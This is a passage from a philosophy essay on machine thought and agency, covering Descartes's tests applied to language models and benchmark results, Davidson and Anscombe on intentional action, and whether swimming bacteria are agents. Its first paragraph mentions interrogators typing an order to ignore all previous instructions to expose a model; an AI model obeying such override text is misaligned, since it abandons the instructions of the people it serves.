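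By Descartes's own standard, language models pass the language test in short written conversations. Interrogators would probably have spotted a program that kept missing the point, since they had 15 minutes to compare it with a real person and the median conversation had 22 messages. But most interrogators made small talk, which is easier than answering "whatever is said". They were also most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words or an order to ignore all previous instructions, although Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these tricks worked or whether skilful interrogators happened to use them.

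### Competence in unfamiliar situations

A list of skills would prove little in the action test, because Descartes expected machines to beat people at particular tasks. A better test would confront a machine with situations that nobody could have built a special part to handle. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, attempts this with turn-based puzzle games. People can solve all of the games, which come without instructions and require the player to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it.

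In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for OpenAI's latest model with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it carries over between moves. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes for itself. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

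The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. TNW also warns against a widely quoted comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol was tested in the Standard harness. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol, with its reasoning retained and its history condensed, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

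The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should succeed with it. But the 99.9% score is more relevant to Descartes's question, because he asked about a whole machine, with whatever parts its builder gave it, and a memory is one of those parts. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move and had to continue from her own notes would also play worse.

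Astra's performance is strong evidence against step 1. It played games that nobody had explained to it, and with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions on 96% of the levels than the median person who completed them. It also wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording details such as the turn, the player's position and the direction the player was facing. The mechanism that produced this did not consist of a separate part for each game.

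A machine that solved every game would still not have passed the action test. ARC Prize says that its environments are deterministic and closed-ended, that they do not represent the complexity of the real world, and that it does not claim Astra has general intelligence. Descartes's test covers "all the occurrences of life", which would include calming a frightened child and noticing that a colleague is lying. Nobody has tested a machine across nearly so wide a range, so his prediction that machines would fail somewhere has not been disproved, though his reason for it looks much weaker than it did.

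### If a machine passes

If a later machine passes both tests, either it thinks or Descartes was wrong that only thought gives such range. Step 3 would be false in either case, because the machine would still be a computer that works by the arrangement of its parts. Descartes relied on step 3 to infer thought from range, so anyone who says that the machine thinks needs another argument, even though he called speech a certain sign of thought.

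The best argument for crediting machines with thought starts from the fact that people credit each other with thoughts because of what they say and do. Turing argued that if people could not tell a machine from a human, they would have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. La Mettrie's answer to the objection that the machine only follows its construction is that people may do so too. The argument is strongest when the behaviour is new. When a player works out the rules of an unexplained game, invents a notation for them and plans several moves ahead, people naturally call that thinking, and refusing to say the same of a machine that does these things can look like prejudice.

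The best case for the other answer is that the same behaviour can have different causes. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text written by people who were thinking, so we should expect apt replies from it whether or not it thinks. Jones and Bergen found that asking witnesses about human experiences was among the least effective ways to spot the machine. They suggest this is because the training data contain so much writing about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

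Probability theory makes the objection more exact. Let $T$ be the claim that a system thinks and $R$ the observation that it replies aptly. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid R)}{P(\neg T \mid R)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)} \times \frac{P(R \mid T)}{P(R \mid \neg T)}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the replies support the claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thinking system would reply aptly with probability 0.9. If the probability of apt replies without thought is 0.0009 for one of Descartes's automata, such replies should multiply the odds that it thinks by 1,000. If that probability is 0.6 for a model trained on human conversation, they should multiply the odds by only 1.5. Descartes's confidence in speech as a sign of thought depended on apt replies being very unlikely without thought.

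Learning from human text does not show that a system lacks thought. Children also learn to talk from people who think, and how an ability was acquired does not establish what it now consists of. Predicting what a person would say next might even require some grasp of what the person is talking about. That is a question for research on the internals of language models. The objection is also weaker when a machine succeeds at unfamiliar games than when it talks fluently about feelings, because in the games it has less to copy.

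Much depends on what "thought" means. If the flight-booking program tells a customer that it is sorry about her cancelled flight, the apology is hardly any evidence that it feels sorry, because it is repeating what thousands of human agents have written. If it then finds an unusual route that gets her to Lisbon before noon, that is better evidence that it keeps track of her deadline and works out how to meet it. This would be cognition in the broad sense, and perhaps representation. But Descartes meant conscious thought, and the program could find the route without any.

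## The argument that action requires beliefs, desires and intentions

Descartes allowed that people and animals do many things without thinking. An argument that draws on two twentieth-century philosophers, Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, leads to the stronger claim that nothing can act at all without cognition:

1. Every agent can act.
2. Every action is intentional under some description.
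3. Nothing acts intentionally without beliefs, desires or intentions.
4. Beliefs, desires and intentions are cognitive states.
5. So every agent can have cognitive states.

The conclusion uses the words "can have" because agents don't act all the time. Someone in a dreamless sleep, for example, is still an agent. If bacteria can't have cognitive states of this kind, the conclusion still implies that they aren't agents. "Cognitive" here means more than processing information, since most philosophers take beliefs and desires to be representations, but none of these states has to be conscious. Step 1 is true by definition and the reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 2, 3 or 4.

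### One action, several descriptions

People do many things unintentionally, which seems to contradict step 2. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, answers with the example of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. According to Davidson, these are four descriptions of one thing the man did. He didn't alert the burglar intentionally, but alerting the burglar was the same event as turning on the light, which he did intentionally, so it was an action of his.

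Let $A(x,e)$ mean that the event $e$ is an action of $x$, and let $I(x,e,d)$ mean that $x$ does $e$ intentionally under the description $d$. Davidson's test is then

$$A(x,e) \leftrightarrow \exists d\; I(x,e,d)$$

Whether a person acted intentionally depends on how one describes the event. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but doesn't intentionally kill Polonius, even though they are the same man. The killing is Hamlet's action however one describes it.

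The test also classifies cases that are otherwise confusing. If a man empties his cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea when it holds coffee, spilling the coffee is his action, because he emptied the cup intentionally. If the coffee spills because somebody jogs his elbow, the spill isn't his action, because he did nothing intentionally. Mistakes also count as actions. Nobody can misread a sign intentionally, but a person who misreads one is intentionally reading it.

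Anscombe picked out intentional actions by asking "Why?" as a request for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* recounts her example of a man moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he says he is operating a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water, and asked why again, he says he is poisoning the people in the house, whose water supply is contaminated. Each answer gives another description under which he acts intentionally. If he were asked why he was doing one of these things and replied that he wasn't aware of doing it, he would not be acting intentionally under that description.

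The man's reply shows that he can't be completely unaware of what he is doing. It doesn't prove Anscombe's stronger view, that people who act intentionally always know what they are doing, because someone can have an inkling of something without knowing it. But even the weaker result connects intentional action with cognition, because the man must have some grasp of what he is doing.

### Reasons and causes

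Anscombe and Davidson share the standard conception of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this conception explains action in terms of intentional action and closely connects acting intentionally with acting for a reason. The standard causal theory adds that an event is an intentional action because the agent's mental states caused it in the right way. Many followers of Anscombe accept the conception but reject the causal theory.

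Step 3 depends on what acting for a reason involves. According to Davidson, an agent who acts for a reason has a "primary reason", which pairs a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind with a belief that this action, described in a particular way, is of that kind. A pro attitude can be anything from a moral principle to a passing urge. The man at the switch wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it. He has no such pair for alerting the burglar, which is why he didn't do that intentionally. If he had no such pair at all, it would be hard to see what his reason for moving his finger could have been.

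Michael Bratman and others think that this leaves out intentions. A man might want clean teeth and believe that he has to visit a dentist to get them, but put off going for years. He sets out only once he *intends* to go, and that intention also settles whether he will go, so he can plan around it. Davidson himself later accepted that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires. Step 3 therefore mentions intentions separately.

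When Davidson published his theory in 1963, many philosophers believed that reasons could not be causes. They did not take "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude", an example from *Reasons, actions, and the will*, to mean that his decision caused him to kneel. One of their arguments was that causes must be logically independent of their effects, and intentions are not logically independent of intentional actions, since nobody can intentionally signal a turn without meaning to. The argument fails because people often describe an event by its cause. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the exposure and the burn are separate events.

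Davidson's positive argument is that a person can have a reason for an action, perform the action and still not have done it for that reason. Suppose Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, believes that he can get both at Gus the Barber, and goes there only for the haircut. Both reasons would justify the trip, but only the haircut explains it, and Davidson thinks this is because the desire for a haircut caused Larry to go. His opponents can instead point out that Larry would have gone even if Gus had sold no soda, but not if Gus had stopped cutting hair. On their view, we can identify Larry's goal from these facts, which do not depend on mental causes.

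Davidson's explanation is simpler, since one naturally wonders what makes it true that Larry would have stayed at home. But the dispute matters less to the cognitive condition than it seems to, because both sides agree that Larry had a goal and some idea of how to reach it. They disagree about whether having a goal consists in having inner states that produce behaviour. If it doesn't, step 3 may still be true, but we learn less from step 4 about what goes on inside an agent.

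### Spiders, reflexes and skill

The best-known counterexample to step 2 comes from Harry Frankfurt. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he pointed out that a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs, and that these movements have a purpose for the spider, since they take it from one place to another. If a draught blew the spider across the table, it would get to the same place without doing anything. The spider seems to be an agent in the first case, and we can see the difference without attributing human-style intentions to it.

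A defender of the argument can say that the spider has simple beliefs and desires, but whether it does depends on what a belief is. Or she can say that the spider doesn't act in the relevant sense. But then step 2 is true only because she has restricted "action" to intentional action, and the argument no longer shows anything about other agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the more modest position that the standard theory describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds, such as minimal agency. This position seems better, because people use the word "agent" to mark the difference between walking and being blown along.

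Human beings also seem to do things without intending them. John Hyman lists ducking to avoid a blow, shifting one's posture to keep one's balance, talking in one's sleep, and laughing. These differ from heartbeats, which happen inside a person but are not things she does. In *On Action and Integration*, Bianchi (2025) sets out Hyman's explanation that an action belongs to the whole person when it results from her cognitive and motor systems working together. Bianchi objects that mental arithmetic is something people do, but it need not involve the motor system. He proposes looking instead at the executive functions, the processes that coordinate a person's other mental operations.

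Hyman's examples are good evidence against step 2. If ducking is an action, it's hard to find a description under which it is intentional, because the person ducks before forming any view about the blow. But the examples are poor evidence that action doesn't require cognition, since Hyman drops the requirement of intentions while still mentioning cognitive systems in his account of human agency. Even for the spider, he appeals to its sensory and motor systems working together, which is information processing in the broad sense.

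Some other apparent counterexamples are weaker. In *Intentional agency*, Lilian O'Brien (2019) mentions people who whistle while they work, or who scratch out the eyes in a photograph of a rival, apparently without any purpose. Davidson has a good reply to these. Someone who says she was whistling "for no reason" means that she had no reason beyond wanting to whistle, and that want is enough for a primary reason.

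Skilled action raises a different problem. An improvising jazz musician responds to the other players too quickly to plan each note. Some philosophers, influenced by robotics and phenomenology, conclude that we should explain such skills by the player's dispositions and by direct guidance from the situation. In their view, an explanation that posits a separate representation for every movement is clumsy and attributes too much to her mind.

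Defenders of the standard theory reply that beliefs and desires can guide an action without conscious deliberation. Davidson gives the example of a cook who adds a spice to a stew to improve the taste. She acts intentionally as long as she *would* have reasoned her way to adding it if she had been aware of her beliefs and desires at the time. Defenders also say that automatic motor routines carry out the details of an action, and that these routines normally serve a longer-term intention, such as a musician's intention to play a gig.

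This reply works for the performance as a whole, since the musician did mean to play. It is less convincing for each finger movement, which the motor system may control without a belief about it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports significant limitations in an early theory that treated a complex action as a chain of reflexes, with feedback from each movement triggering the next. Researchers now study the representations involved in producing movement. These are cognitive too, but a state that sets how hard a finger presses is not a belief that the musician could use as a premise. So skill, like ducking, fits the claim that action requires cognition better than the claim that it requires beliefs.

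### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that a movement becomes an action because an act of will precedes it. Suppose that every action requires an earlier act of thought. If the act of thought is itself an action, it requires another one before it, and so on:

$$a_0 \text{ requires } a_1, \quad a_1 \text{ requires } a_2, \quad a_2 \text{ requires } a_3, \;\dots$$

Nobody could finish such a series, so nobody could scratch their nose. But people do scratch their noses, so some actions must be possible without an earlier act of thought.

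The regress refutes the claim that people must always think before they act, but it doesn't refute step 3. Beliefs and desires are states, and a person doesn't have to do anything to be in them. A woman who has believed since childhood that the switch is by the door needs no new act of thought to use that belief. Some philosophers hold that acts of will produce all bodily actions, and they stop the regress by saying that an act of will is an action by nature and doesn't need another act of will to produce it. But this assumes what a theory of action should explain.

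Alfred Mele proposes a way to keep decisions from restarting the regress. If deciding to take the early flight is an action, then by step 2 it must be intentional under some description, but it would be absurd if a traveller had to intend to decide on the early flight before deciding on it. On Mele's account, she intends only to settle the question of which flight to take. Her decision is intentional under the description "settling the question", just as the man's action was intentional under the description "turning on the light". She can acquire this intention without first deciding to.

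### Davidson's climber

Davidson also produced the most troublesome example for his own theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hands loosen and the other man falls. The climber's mental states caused the movement that they gave him a reason to make, but he didn't let go intentionally, or even act at all. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

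In another kind of deviant chain, the agent does act but gets the result by luck. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. One can exclude this case by requiring the result to come about roughly as the agent planned. The climber's case is harder because the causal chain goes wrong between his mental states and the movement of his hands.

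Several philosophers have proposed that the agent's movements must be sensitive to what the task requires. If the rope had been sticky, someone letting go on purpose would have opened his hands wider, whereas the climber's nervousness would have had the same effect as before. Frankfurt proposed that what matters is whether the agent guides the movement while it is happening, not what came before it. There is no agreed solution. In a 1963 footnote, Davidson looked forward to a statement of sufficient conditions for intentional action, but he later gave up hope of providing one.

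The climber does not refute the argument at the start of this section, because step 3 is only the claim that mental states are necessary for action. But his case makes the spider a bigger problem for the argument. The climber has the relevant belief and desire, but he has lost control of his hands and does not act. The spider controls its legs as it walks, and so acts, even though it may have no beliefs or desires. Perhaps control makes a movement an action, and beliefs and desires matter in human beings because they often provide that control. A defender of the argument can reply that controlling a movement towards a goal already requires representing the goal, but she would need to argue for that separately.

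Some critics think deviant chains point to a deeper fault. Frederick Stoutland, in a passage that Leiter Reports (2011) quotes, says that in Davidson's picture beliefs and desires cause bodily movements, which cause events outside the body, such as a light going on. The critics complain that nobody *does* anything in this picture, because it contains only events that cause other events. O'Brien illustrates the complaint with a computer whose designer built in a state like a desire. In certain circumstances the state has an 80% chance of being suppressed and a 20% chance of guiding the computer's behaviour. The designer hasn't fixed the outcome, but it is still unclear whether the computer controls what it does or is merely where these events occur.

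Mele replies that the agent is the human being who acts, and that critics shouldn't look for it among that person's mental states, since a desire cannot deliberate or decide. This is a good answer for people but helps less with O'Brien's computer, because the question there is whether the whole computer acts. The critics still have to explain what more the computer would need to be an agent.

### What it takes to have a belief

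Steps 3 and 4 both depend on what it takes to have a belief. Davidson gave the most demanding answer, that only creatures with a language have beliefs. He argued, in outline, that a believer must understand that beliefs can be mistaken, and that this understanding requires communication with others. Together with step 2, his answer implies that no animal without language ever acts.

That is very hard to accept. O'Brien describes a hungry cat that is stalking a pigeon when it notices a large dog approaching. The cat gives up the hunt, lies down in the sun and watches whether the dog leaves. It may be unable to think of the dog as a *reason* to retreat, as a child might think that she shouldn't take an apple because it belongs to her friend. But the cat takes in new information, and what it does next depends on both that information and what it wants. O'Brien contrasts it with an imagined bee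 that keeps trying to reach some nectar however much evidence it has of a barrier in the way. She suggests the bee may have no desire at all, only a state that registers nectar and causes it to fly.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is far less demanding. On this approach, we may credit something with beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. An observer can predict that the cat will retreat by assuming that it wants the pigeon but believes the dog is dangerous. She can likewise predict that the flight-booking program will book the early flight by assuming that it wants to get the customer to Lisbon by noon and believes that only the early flight will arrive in time. She does not need to look inside the cat or the program.

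Realists hold that a system has beliefs only if it has internal states with the right contents. Neuroscience offers some support for internal representations in general. Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, mentions cells in the hippocampus that respond to particular places. The brain uses their activity to build the spatial representations that guide navigation. Beliefs and intentions are harder to find. *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action* argues that it is far from obvious where they fit in the processes that current models of decision-making describe, and that they can be matched to those processes in several ways. This is awkward for the causal theory, which needs such states to be real causes even in people.

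Nicholas Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, thinks that realists about agency have overlooked the need for some unity of purpose. The intentional stance already requires coherence, because an observer can predict a system from its beliefs and desires only if its behaviour is coherent. Realism does not, because a system might have many genuine representations that work against each other. Shea's example is a person at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of his friends. If he gave up one for the sake of the other and then did the opposite a moment later, he would undermine both goals, however cleverly he pursued each of them. He needs a fairly stable way of weighing them.

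Shea therefore wants realist accounts of agency to include mechanisms for coherence. He is right to treat coherence as a matter of degree, since people are often incoherent. Davidson considered people irrational when they act against their own best judgement, but he still counted what they do as intentional action.

The accounts lead to different conclusions about the same systems. Suppose three programs book flights without conversing with anybody. One looks up its response in an enormous table. Another stores the fares and the customer's deadline and calculates with them. The third also calculates, but it has separate goals of saving money and saving time and no way to weigh them against each other, so it keeps booking and cancelling flights.

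| System | Has a language | Easy to predict from beliefs and desires | Calculates with internal representations | Also has mechanisms for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Brien's cat | no | yes | probably | probably |
| Table program | no | yes | no | no |
| Calculating program | no | yes | yes | yes, if it can weigh price against time |
| Program with clashing goals | no | hardly | yes | no |

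The table program and the calculating program may behave identically, so someone taking the intentional stance cannot tell them apart, but a realist can. The program with clashing goals fits the intentional stance poorly, even though its representations are as real as the calculating program's.

The argument that action requires cognition changes with the account of belief it uses. If beliefs require language, step 3 is a substantial claim, but accepting it along with step 2 means denying that the cat acts. If beliefs require only that an observer can predict the system's behaviour, the spider probably has them, and step 2 is easier to defend. But then the table program has them too, and calling its states "cognitive" adds nothing to a description of its behaviour. On the realist accounts, the conclusion is a definite claim about what is inside every agent, and we can't tell whether the spider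 fits it just by watching it cross the table.

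## Bacteria and other candidates for agency without cognition

The spider is an awkward test case because it has a nervous system and may have simple beliefs. A bacterium has no nervous system, yet it swims towards food and away from harmful chemicals, and biologists know much of the chemistry behind these movements. If its swimming is action and it has no cognition, then agency does not require cognition. Some critics of this argument say that bacteria have cognition, while others say that bacteria don't act.

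### How E. coli swims towards food

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, swims by rotating six to eight stiff filaments called flagella. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell "tumbles", which changes its direction but hardly moves it. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, runs last about 1 second on average and tumbles about 0.1 seconds when there is no gradient. An average run covers 35 micrometres, and in a thin liquid the direction changes by an average of 68° from one run to the next. Random motion of the surrounding molecules can also turn the cell by as much as 90° in 10 seconds.

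The cell tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant is rising and more often while it is falling. Each tumble turns the cell by a random amount, so it doesn't steer towards food. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell moves along a line at 35 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the food and 0.8 seconds away from it. One run in each direction, with two tumbles, takes 2.5 seconds and brings the cell 24.5 micrometres closer.

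This works only if something in the cell responds to whether the concentration is rising. As *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains, a bacterium is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends while it swims, so it compares them over time. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes the signalling that controls the tumbles:

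1. Molecules of the attractant bind to receptors in the cell's outer layers.
2. The receptors change shape and inhibit an enzyme called CheA.
3. CheA then attaches fewer phosphate groups to a protein called CheY.
4. CheY with a phosphate group causes tumbling, so the cell tumbles less and the run lasts longer.

With these steps alone, the cell would respond to the amount of attractant, whether or not that amount had changed. A slower process makes the comparison possible. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes how one enzyme adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, mainly to inactive receptors, making them more active. Another enzyme removes the tags from active receptors, making them less active. After a rise in attractant has inhibited the receptors, the added methyl groups gradually restore their activity.

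A simplified model shows why this amounts to a comparison with the past. Let $\ell$ be the inhibiting effect of the attractant, $m$ the activating effect of methylation, $a$ the activity of the receptors and $a_0$ their normal activity. Then

$$a = m - \ell, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = k(a_0 - a)$$

where $k$ is the speed of methylation. If the attractant stays constant, methylation changes until $a = a_0$, so the cell tumbles at its usual rate however much attractant there is. If the attractant's effect rises steadily, the solution settles to

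$$m(t) = a_0 + \ell\!\left(t - \tfrac{1}{k}\right), \qquad a(t) = a_0 - \left[\ell(t) - \ell\!\left(t - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)\right]$$

Methylation lags behind the attractant level by $1/k$ seconds, and the receptors' activity drops by the difference between the present level and the earlier one. In a real cell the lag is a few seconds, and biologists call methylation the cell's short-term memory. *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis* reports that the system is also sensitive enough to respond when the number of occupied receptors changes by about one part in a thousand.

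### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue that a swimming bacterium is a genuine agent. They object that most definitions of agency, including Russell and Norvig's, rely on words such as "perceiving" and "acting", which need explaining just as much. They propose three conditions for agency that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

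First, an agent must be a distinct individual. A table, a lamp and a computer make up one thing, a "workplace", only because an observer is interested in grouping them. A cell, by contrast, produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. An individual in this sense is a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the network.

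Second, an agent must be the source of the interaction, a condition the paper calls interactional asymmetry. This can't simply mean that the agent supplies the energy, because a gliding bird uses the wind. Nor is it enough to look for statistical signs of influence, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move through the air in much the same way. The paper's solution is that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

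$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

$S$ and $E$ are the states of the agent and the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions on their interaction. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. In the third, the agent's state changes some of those conditions, $p$, during an interval $T$. The diver's muscles launch her from the ledge, and then she falls under gravity. In *E. coli*, the corresponding change is to how often the flagella reverse. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller often has some choice about what to treat as a condition and what as an ordinary variable, so the equations don't identify agents automatically.

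Third, there must be a norm by which the interaction succeeds or fails for the agent itself. The paper gives these verdicts on five cases:

| Case | Distinct individual | Source of the interaction | Norm of its own | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
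| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The tremor comes from the person's own body but isn't aimed at anything. The kitten benefits from being warm, but its mother does the warming.

### Why the norm comes from self-maintenance

Barandiaran and colleagues want a norm that doesn't depend on an observer, and they base it on the fact that a living thing has to keep rebuilding itself. If a bacterium doesn't get nutrients, its chemical processes stop and it ceases to exist. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the bacterium because of how it is organised. The laws of nature can't supply a norm, because a planet, for example, can't fail to follow them. An observer could supply one by deciding that a system ought to do something, but success or failure would then be relative to the observer's interests.

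A candle flame shows that self-maintenance is not enough for agency. The flame keeps itself going because its heat melts the wax, and burning the wax produces more heat. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) discusses two ways to tell flames and hurricanes from bacteria. The biologist Howard Pattee requires that a system be able to select between alternatives. Di Paolo requires adaptivity, a system's ability to improve its situation when conditions threaten it. A bacterium does this when it tumbles more often as food thins out, whereas a flame only shrinks as its wax runs out.

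On this account, the robots and computer models of 2009 were not agents. A designer decides where a robot begins and ends and what counts as success for it, and the robot usually continues to exist whether or not it reaches its target. Similarly, a thermostat is not harmed by missing its set temperature. The paper recommends against treating a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function fixed from outside. It found that some chemical models reproduced how an individual forms but left out its behaviour, while work in robotics reproduced behaviour that did not affect whether the robot kept itself in existence.

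The paper says being alive is sufficient for agency, provided the organism has to regulate its interactions, but it doesn't say that life is necessary. It suggests that a robot might have habits that persist only as long as it keeps acting on them, and that these habits could supply a norm without any metabolism. Habits also help the account cover human beings, who often act against their own survival. Smoking a cigarette does nothing for a smoker's metabolism, but it helps maintain her habit.

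One problem with applying the account to *E. coli* concerns mistakes. If a chemical fits the bacterium's receptors but is useless as food, the bacterium will still swim towards it, which looks like a failed action. But the paper's formal definition counts a change as adaptive only if it helps to maintain some of the system's processes. This change doesn't, so the bacterium would stop being an agent just when it made a mistake. The definition would work better if it required only that changes of this kind *usually* help.

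The second problem is harder to fix. According to the paper, the organism as a whole must regulate the interaction, and a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the organism's state doesn't count. Its table therefore specifies chemotaxis (swimming along chemical gradients) that depends on metabolism. But the signalling steps described above respond to what binds to the receptors, and none of them detects whether the cell is starving or well fed. The cell's metabolism builds and powers the signalling machinery, but metabolism does the same for the mechanisms that produce reflexes, and the paper leaves open whether reflexes are actions. If they aren't, a run up a gradient may not count as one either.

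### Burge's primitive agency and Fulda's middle ground

Burge's *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009) also separates agency from cognition, but it doesn't require an organism to produce its own boundaries. For Burge, primitive agency is behaviour that comes from the whole organism and serves its functions. Swimming towards food qualifies, but digestion doesn't, because only a part of the organism does it. An organism can be a primitive agent without perceiving anything. In *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge calls perception "a sensory capacity for objectified representation" and distinguishes it from merely registering information through the senses. A bacterium registers chemicals, but it doesn't separate what is in the water from what is happening at its receptors.

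Burge's view explains why a swimming cell differs from one carried along by a current, and it gives the right result for Frankfurt's spider. But the distinction between the whole organism and its parts is hard to apply to something as small as a bacterium. The flagella and the signalling proteins are parts, and it isn't obvious what else the whole cell contributes to a particular tumble.

Fulda (2017) argues in *Natural Agency* that people misdescribe bacteria because they assume agency presupposes cognition, a view he calls Cartesian. Those who hold this view must choose between mechanism, which treats bacteria as mere automata, and intellectualism, which gives them full-blown cognition. Fulda rejects both because he thinks bacteria are too adaptive to be automata but lack a cognitive agent's open-ended responsiveness to rational norms. He defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances,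 the opportunities for action that an environment offers an organism. He holds that agency comes in degrees, from single cells to cognitive agents.

The label "Cartesian" fits Descartes only loosely, since he said that thought doesn't guide some human actions. But Fulda's demand for open-endedness is close to Descartes's action test, and *E. coli* would fail that test because it responds to a limited range of stimuli by tumbling earlier or later. The weaker part of Fulda's argument is the claim that bacteria are too adaptive to be machines. The signalling pathway is a mechanism, and it is adaptive because of how it works. Fulda could drop the claim and keep the rest of the argument, since a mechanism can be an agent unless "mechanism" is defined as something that doesn't act.

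### Basal cognition

Pamela Lyon, Michael Levin and other researchers who study what they call basal cognition hold that bacteria do have cognition. If they are right, bacteria are not a counterexample to the claim that agency requires cognition. Their reasoning, as Brancazio and Meyer (2023) explain it in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, is that scientists can study respiration in very different organisms because they agree on what it does for an organism, but they have no such agreement about cognition. These researchers therefore propose to study cognition by its role in meeting an organism's needs, whether or not neurons carry it out. They count sensing, memory, decision making, learning and goal-directedness, among other processes, as part of cognition.

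Chemotaxis is one of their standard examples because it combines chemical sensing, a memory for comparing concentrations and switching between two kinds of movement. The machinery is fairly complex. Brancazio and Meyer mention an estimated 8,000 receptors in one bacterium, built from five types of protein, and two feedback cycles that run at different speeds. Chemotaxis counts as cognition in the broad sense because a bacterium acquires information when molecules bind to its receptors, stores it in methyl groups and uses it to time its tumbles.

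Critics reasonably object that this stretches "cognition" until the thesis that agency requires it becomes trivial. If cognition is whatever information processing an organism uses to meet its needs, and a minimal agent is a system that regulates its interactions to keep itself going, then minimal agents have cognition almost by definition. Defenders can reply that "respiration" is a broad term too, and biologists have learned a great deal by using it. But yeast respires without having lungs, and bacteria could likewise have cognition in the broad sense without having beliefs, or even representations.

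The methylation level is a fairly strong candidate for a representation, because it depends on the recent concentration and the cell uses it as a stand-in for that concentration. If an experimenter could add methyl groups directly, the cell would start tumbling as though the attractant had become scarcer. One could say that the cell's record of the concentration was then wrong, or, with Burge, that a chemical process had simply had its usual effect and the idea of error adds nothing to the explanation. In the model above, the lag $1/k$ already explains why the cell tumbles when it does.

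Brancazio and Meyer describe basal cognition as an approach to research and deny that it settles what cognition must be. The approach is therefore less useful as a reply to the counterexample, because deciding to study bacteria alongside animals doesn't show that the two have the same kind of cognition. Brancazio and Meyer put the burden of proof on people who want a narrower definition, and they criticise Fulda, among others, for adopting a theory of cognition before establishing which behaviour it should explain. But Fulda's narrower definition is useful because it separates creatures that can respond to reasons in an open-ended way from those that can't, and people need some word for that difference.

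A simpler cell might be a better counterexample, even to the broad thesis. Barandiaran and colleagues mention cells that regulate their internal ion concentrations by pumping ions across their membranes against a chemical gradient. A cell whose pumps responded only to the current concentration could still meet all three conditions, since it would be an individual, it would change its exchange with the environment, and it would die if the pumps failed. But it would keep no record of anything, so by the broad definition it would be an agent without cognition. Someone could answer that the concentration is a record of how well the pumps have been working. But then nearly every physical state would be a record of something, and requiring stored information would rule out very little.

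### Oil droplets that follow gradients

Researchers have made oil droplets that propel themselves through water, avoid obstacles and follow chemical gradients. Brancazio and Meyer say that anyone who didn't know what the droplets were might think they were chasing food or avoiding harm. A droplet can follow a gradient because the chemical acts more strongly on one side of its surface than on the other, which sets up a flow that carries it along. It doesn't need to compare current and earlier concentrations.

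The philosopher Patrick McGivern presents a dilemma about these droplets: either they are instances of cognition, or they aren't valuable as minimal models of it. The dilemma relies on an account of models in physics by Robert Batterman and Collin Rice. A very simple simulation of a fluid can explain how real fluids flow because it has the essential features of flow, and so it counts as a case of flow itself. If the same holds for gradient-following, we can learn about cognition from an oil droplet only if the droplet has some cognition itself.

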